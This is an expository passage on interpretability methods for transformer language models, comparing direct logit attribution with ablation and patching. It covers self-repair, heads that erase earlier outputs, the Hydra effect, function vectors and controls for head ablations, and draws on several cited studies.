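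Suppose a model gives "Paris" a logit of 5.0, and one head adds 1.0 of this. If we remove the head and hold everything else fixed, the logit falls to 4.0. If we let the later heads respond, it falls only to 4.7. The direct effect of the removal is −1.0 and the total effect is −0.3. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call the difference self-repair:

self-repair = total effect − direct effect = −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7

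Two different mechanisms could produce these numbers.

| Mechanism | Run | The head | Later heads | Everything else | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | Normal | 1.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Backup | Head removed | 0.0 | 0.7 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Erasure | Normal | 1.0 | −0.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Erasure | Head removed | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Removing the head lowers the logit by 0.3 with either backup or erasure. With backup, the head does supply 1.0 in normal use, so the removal experiment understates its importance. With erasure, the logit share overstates the head's importance, because later heads cancel most of its output in every normal run. A researcher has to compare the later heads' shares before and after the removal to tell the two cases apart.

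### Later heads that erase an early output

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of erasure in GELU-4L, a small research model with four layers. They ran it on 300 text samples and measured how much of a head's output b was still present in the residual stream a at later points:

projection ratio = a · b / ‖b‖²

A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means it is gone. For head L0H2, the ratio stayed at about 1 from when the head wrote its output until the end of layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2, and together they typically removed about 91% of its output.

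Janiak and colleagues checked that the six heads were responding to L0H2 by subtracting its output from the state those heads use to compute their value vectors. The ratio then stayed at 0.91 after layer 2, so most of the erasure depends on the later heads reading what L0H2 wrote.

Direct logit attribution assigns large contributions to both L0H2 and the heads that erase its output. At each position in 30 texts, Janiak and colleagues measured which of the model's two most likely next tokens L0H2 favoured and which the erasing heads favoured. When L0H2 favoured one token, the erasing heads tended to favour the other, with a correlation of −0.70. On average, they cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution.

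The researchers then wrote prompts to exploit this. L0H2's output consistently points towards the unembedding vectors of a few tokens, including "bottom". For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model prefers "bottom" to "top" by 1.07 logits, and direct logit attribution suggests that L0H2 helps produce this preference. But when the researchers gave L0H2 unrelated text as input, its share of the logit difference hardly changed. The same swap strongly affected the four other heads with the largest shares.

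L0H2's share is nearly the same for any text, so it can't be evidence that the head used the words about the cupboard. This narrower conclusion seems safer than Janiak and colleagues' conclusion that L0H2 doesn't directly contribute to the prediction, because a constant share still enters the sum, although the later heads then remove much of it.

Their remedy is to add activation patching and to test prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant preference for "bottom" helps on some and hurts on others. Averaging over many cupboard prompts would repeat the mistake.

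#### Corrections in larger models

GELU-4L is tiny, and the example concerns a single head, but Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related pattern in whole layers of much larger models. In the Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 families, a layer's output tends to point partly against the previous layer's output, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If the two outputs have the same magnitude, the second removes about a fifth of the first.

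When Patrawala and colleagues doubled one layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, so the later layer responds to the earlier one. But among the directions in which the earlier layer wrote most, the next layer almost fully reversed some and strengthened others by about half. A token list from a middle-layer head could therefore include both tokens that survive and tokens that disappear one layer later.

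The pattern is absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. Much of the work on reading heads used GPT-2, so that work may make token lists look more dependable than they are in newer models. But Patrawala and colleagues didn't test single heads or read outputs as tokens. MLPs seem to do most of the correcting, and they also correct the attention output just before them. The outputs of different attention layers tend to agree, so the six erasing heads in GELU-4L may be unusual.

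Large shares that cancel each other are common even without a known erasing head. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) split predictions from 18 models into shares for single neurons and single channels of attention heads. The shares against the predicted token typically added up to seven times the net total in its favour. Oskin found no sign that the opposing shares came from a rival prediction, and attributes them mostly to processes that keep the residual stream organised. A large logit share is therefore weak evidence of importance unless a researcher also checks what cancels it.

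### Later layers that compensate

McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers from Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer Google DeepMind model, by replacing each layer's output with its output on other prompts. They did this on 1,209 prompts that ask for facts and measured the logit of the token that the model originally ranked first.

In most layers, removal hurt the prediction less than losing the direct effect alone would. One would expect it to hurt at least as much, because later layers also lose information they might need. In one example, after the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the correct answer than it normally does. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

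Late MLPs also contributed to the recovery. They normally lower the logit of the predicted token, and they lowered it less when the layer promoting that token was removed. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, backup and this reduced erasure together restored about 70% of the lost logit, the same proportion as in the worked example.

Wang and colleagues had suggested that models learn backups because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But DeepMind trained Chinchilla without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause of the effect.

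#### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda removed one head at a time, a less drastic change than removing a whole layer, and used ordinary text, a broader test than factual prompts. They used a million tokens for Pythia-1B and repeated the experiment on other models, including GPT-2 and Llama models. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

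Later layers compensated for the removal of many late heads, but usually only partly, and the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes they overcompensated, so that removing a head that had raised the correct token's logit increased that logit further. Head L20H14 in Pythia-410M had large direct effects on some tokens, but these showed no clear relation to the effect of removing it. A simple correction, such as assuming that later layers restore 70% of every head's effect, would therefore fail.

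Part of the repair comes from a few neurons that normally erase what the head wrote. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of the direct effect of head L30H8 in over 40% of cases. Rushing and Nanda looked at which neurons did this in Pythia-160M and found different ones on different prompts.

#### The final norm's share

Some of the repair involves no head or neuron at all. Removing a head usually makes the final state shorter, so the final norm divides by a smaller number s′ instead of s and the remaining logits grow. If nothing else comes after the head, then

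total effect = (s/s′ − 1) × logit + (s/s′) × direct effect

Here the logit is the original one, measured relative to the average over all tokens. Suppose it is 15, the direct effect is −0.5, and s/s′ is 1.02. The total effect is then 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21. The norm's rescaling offsets more than half of the loss, even though no other component has compensated for the head.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that the norm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat this as rough because the ratios become extreme when the direct effect is small, and they capped each ratio between 0 and 100%. The measured effect of removing a head also depends on what replaces its output. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, setting the output to zero could raise the correct token's logit even when the head's direct effect was positive.

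This part of self-repair may have little effect on which token the model predicts. If the strongest competitor in the example has a logit of 13, the token leads by 2, and the norm adds only 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 to that lead, compared with 0.3 to the token's logit. Oskin recommends measuring this lead for a similar reason, since comparing raw logits on GPT-2 made the actual loss from removing components look like a gain.

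#### Getting around compensation

Rushing and Nanda recommend replacing the head's output with something other than zero, or freezing the norm while removing the head. Another option is to remove a group of heads that do the same job, so that fewer backups remain. Rushing and Nanda think partial repair is manageable when the goal is to find the main heads involved in a task, because a few heads matter far more than the rest and would still stand out. Heads near the cutoff are more likely to be misclassified.

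If later layers fully compensated for a head's removal, whether to call the head important would depend on the purpose. We need to know what the head contributes in the intact model to explain how the model normally reaches its answer, but we need the total effect of removing the head to predict what the model will do without it.

### Heads that work through later layers

A head can also affect the prediction by changing what later layers do. The previous-token head described earlier helps an induction head find the right name without directly raising that name's logit. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found heads that pass on more abstract information about which task the model should perform.

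They gave models prompts with several worked examples, such as pairs of opposites, followed by a new word. For each head, they averaged its output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with that average. The head's score was the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer, averaged over tasks.

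In GPT-J, which has 28 layers of 16 heads, the ten highest-scoring heads were mostly in the early and middle layers. Todd and colleagues summed these heads' average outputs on a task to get the task's function vector. On prompts with no examples, adding this vector at layer 9 raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the average residual stream instead raised it only to 9.5%. In Llama 2 70B, the function vector raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%.

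The vector works much less well when added in late layers. If it worked by directly raising the logit of the answer, adding it late should work too. The vector also can't contain the answer, because the same vector works for every question in a task. The country-to-capital vector can make capitals more likely in general, but later layers have to choose Paris for France.

#### What the tokens leave out

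Todd and colleagues also read these vectors through the unembedding. The top tokens for the country-to-capital vector were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", and the top tokens for the pluralizing vector were plural nouns. The antonym vector gave words such as "negate" and "destroy", which suggest reversal but are not answers to particular questions. The English-to-French vector gave mostly meaningless fragments, even though it made the model translate.

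Todd and colleagues tested whether the tokens explain the effect by replacing the function vector with a new one. They searched for a vector that, when decoded, reproduced the original's probabilities for either the top 100 tokens or all 50,000 or so in the vocabulary. The table shows accuracy on prompts with no examples.

| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
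|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The vectors rebuilt from 100 tokens matched those tokens' probabilities almost perfectly, but most of them hardly worked. Accuracy fell by 25 percentage points even for capitals, where the token list looks like a full explanation. Results for capitals also varied widely between runs, so the even lower score with all tokens may be partly noise.

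The last column is harder to interpret. An exact match on all tokens would almost completely determine the vector's direction but not its length, because the final norm removes length before the unembedding. The remaining loss could come from the wrong length, or from small errors in directions that barely affect the token probabilities but matter to later layers. The test is therefore strong evidence that a list of top tokens misses much of what these heads pass on, but weaker evidence that the full set of scores does.

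The remedy for heads like these is to choose them by their causal effect, as Todd and colleagues did, and read their tokens afterwards. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) uses the same kind of causal score, averaged over 37 tasks. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) also checks the chosen heads by removing growing sets of them from Llama-3.1-70B as it runs on normal prompts. This is a different test from restoring one head on a damaged prompt, since a head could do well when restored even if the model doesn't need it on an intact prompt.

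### Where the two effects agree

In Chinchilla 7B, McGrath and colleagues found that the direct and total effects of removing a layer correlated well only in the late layers. Removing an early layer had a large total effect but almost no direct effect. In the middle layers, the direct effect was often larger than the total effect because later layers compensated for the removal.

This is because only computation after the head writes can make the two effects differ. In a 32-layer model, a head in the first layer can affect 31 later layers, while a head in the last layer can affect at most one MLP and the final norm. Oskin measured how much of a vector's direction remains in the final state after the vector enters the residual stream of a GPT-2-size model. A vector written before the second layer keeps about a tenth of its direction, and one written in the last third keeps up to eight tenths.

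A late position doesn't guarantee that the sizes match. Many of the heads for which Rushing and Nanda found self-repair are in late layers, where direct effects are large enough for their loss to be visible. Pythia-1B showed some repair even for last-layer heads. Its MLPs run in parallel with its heads, so only the final norm can be responsible for repair in the last layer.

#### Tests on newer models

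Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, measured the causal effects of heads in Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers of 40 heads, as the model chose diagnosis codes for hospital discharge summaries and wrote each code one token at a time. Saha Roy first screened the heads with a fast estimate of their effects. The estimate matched the exact effects only moderately well, so the main tests removed or copied the heads themselves. Of the 40 heads that mattered most for a code's first letter, none were in the first 12 layers and 24 were in layers 24 to 31. At least eight layers follow those 24 heads, and these later layers could make the heads' total effects differ from their direct effects. In the LOCOS experiments on two other recent models, direct scores and patching picked mostly different heads.

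Oskin's results are more favourable to direct attribution. Removing the 4, 16 or 64 components with the largest direct contributions lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42% to 50% of the sum of those contributions, so direct attribution overstated the loss by about a factor of two. But the components it ranked highest did matter, since removing the top 128 changed nearly every prediction, while removing 128 at random changed at most 5%. Twelve models from other developers, with up to seven billion parameters, showed a similar contrast. These components are neurons and single attention channels, so the result may not apply to whole heads.

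Direct logit attribution can also select too many components. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studies a transformer that finds mathematical formulas to fit data. In that model, direct logit attribution selected larger sets of components than patching did, and its ranking had no obvious cutoff. The model doesn't process ordinary language, but the large contributions that cancel each other out in language models could cause the same problem.

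#### When patching answers the wrong question

*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) argues for direct attribution when a prompt's examples contradict each other. In these prompts, some heads detect the conflict and others later resolve it. Patching in a detecting head's output from a consistent prompt removes the conflict, so the answer improves and the head appears to have resolved a conflict that it only detected.

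This objection is fair when patching is used to find the heads that choose the answer, but the patching result is still correct, since the earlier head did affect the answer. The two measures are therefore more useful together. A head with a large total effect and a small direct effect probably works through later layers, while a small total effect and a large direct effect suggest erasure or compensation.

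### Controls for removing heads

An intervention can also mislead. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes an easy coding mistake to make, which is setting part of the attention layer's output to zero after the multiplication by W_O. This removes some coordinates of every head's output instead of one head's whole output. The change has to happen before W_O, or to that head's own contribution to the result.

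Accuracy can also miss a head's effect. If a model gets every answer right by a wide margin, removing a useful head may shrink the correct token's lead while accuracy stays at 100%. Comparisons with random heads are more informative when those heads come from the same layers as the heads being tested, which was not the case in the MAPS removals. The researcher should also choose the heads on one set of prompts and test them on another. With these controls, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* still found five heads whose effects exceeded the random and layer-matched baselines, but it couldn't establish that they were specific to the task.

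Saha Roy ranked heads by their causal effect on the choice of a code's first letter, rather than by their token lists, and tested the top eight as a group. Replacing their outputs with averages removed 62% of the model's preference for that letter. Copying their outputs into another patient's document restored 67% of the original decision. Eight random heads, used as a control, had no effect in either test.

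Random heads weren't a sufficient control for larger groups, though. Removing the 40 lowest-ranked heads eliminated 89% of the preference, apparently because some of them matter for almost anything the model writes. When Saha Roy applied the same procedure at positions where the model wasn't choosing a code, 309 heads still had significant positive effects. Saha Roy therefore subtracted each head's effect at those positions before ranking the heads. A researcher who removes a readable head could use the same correction to check whether the head matters for the tokens on its list or for the model's output in general.
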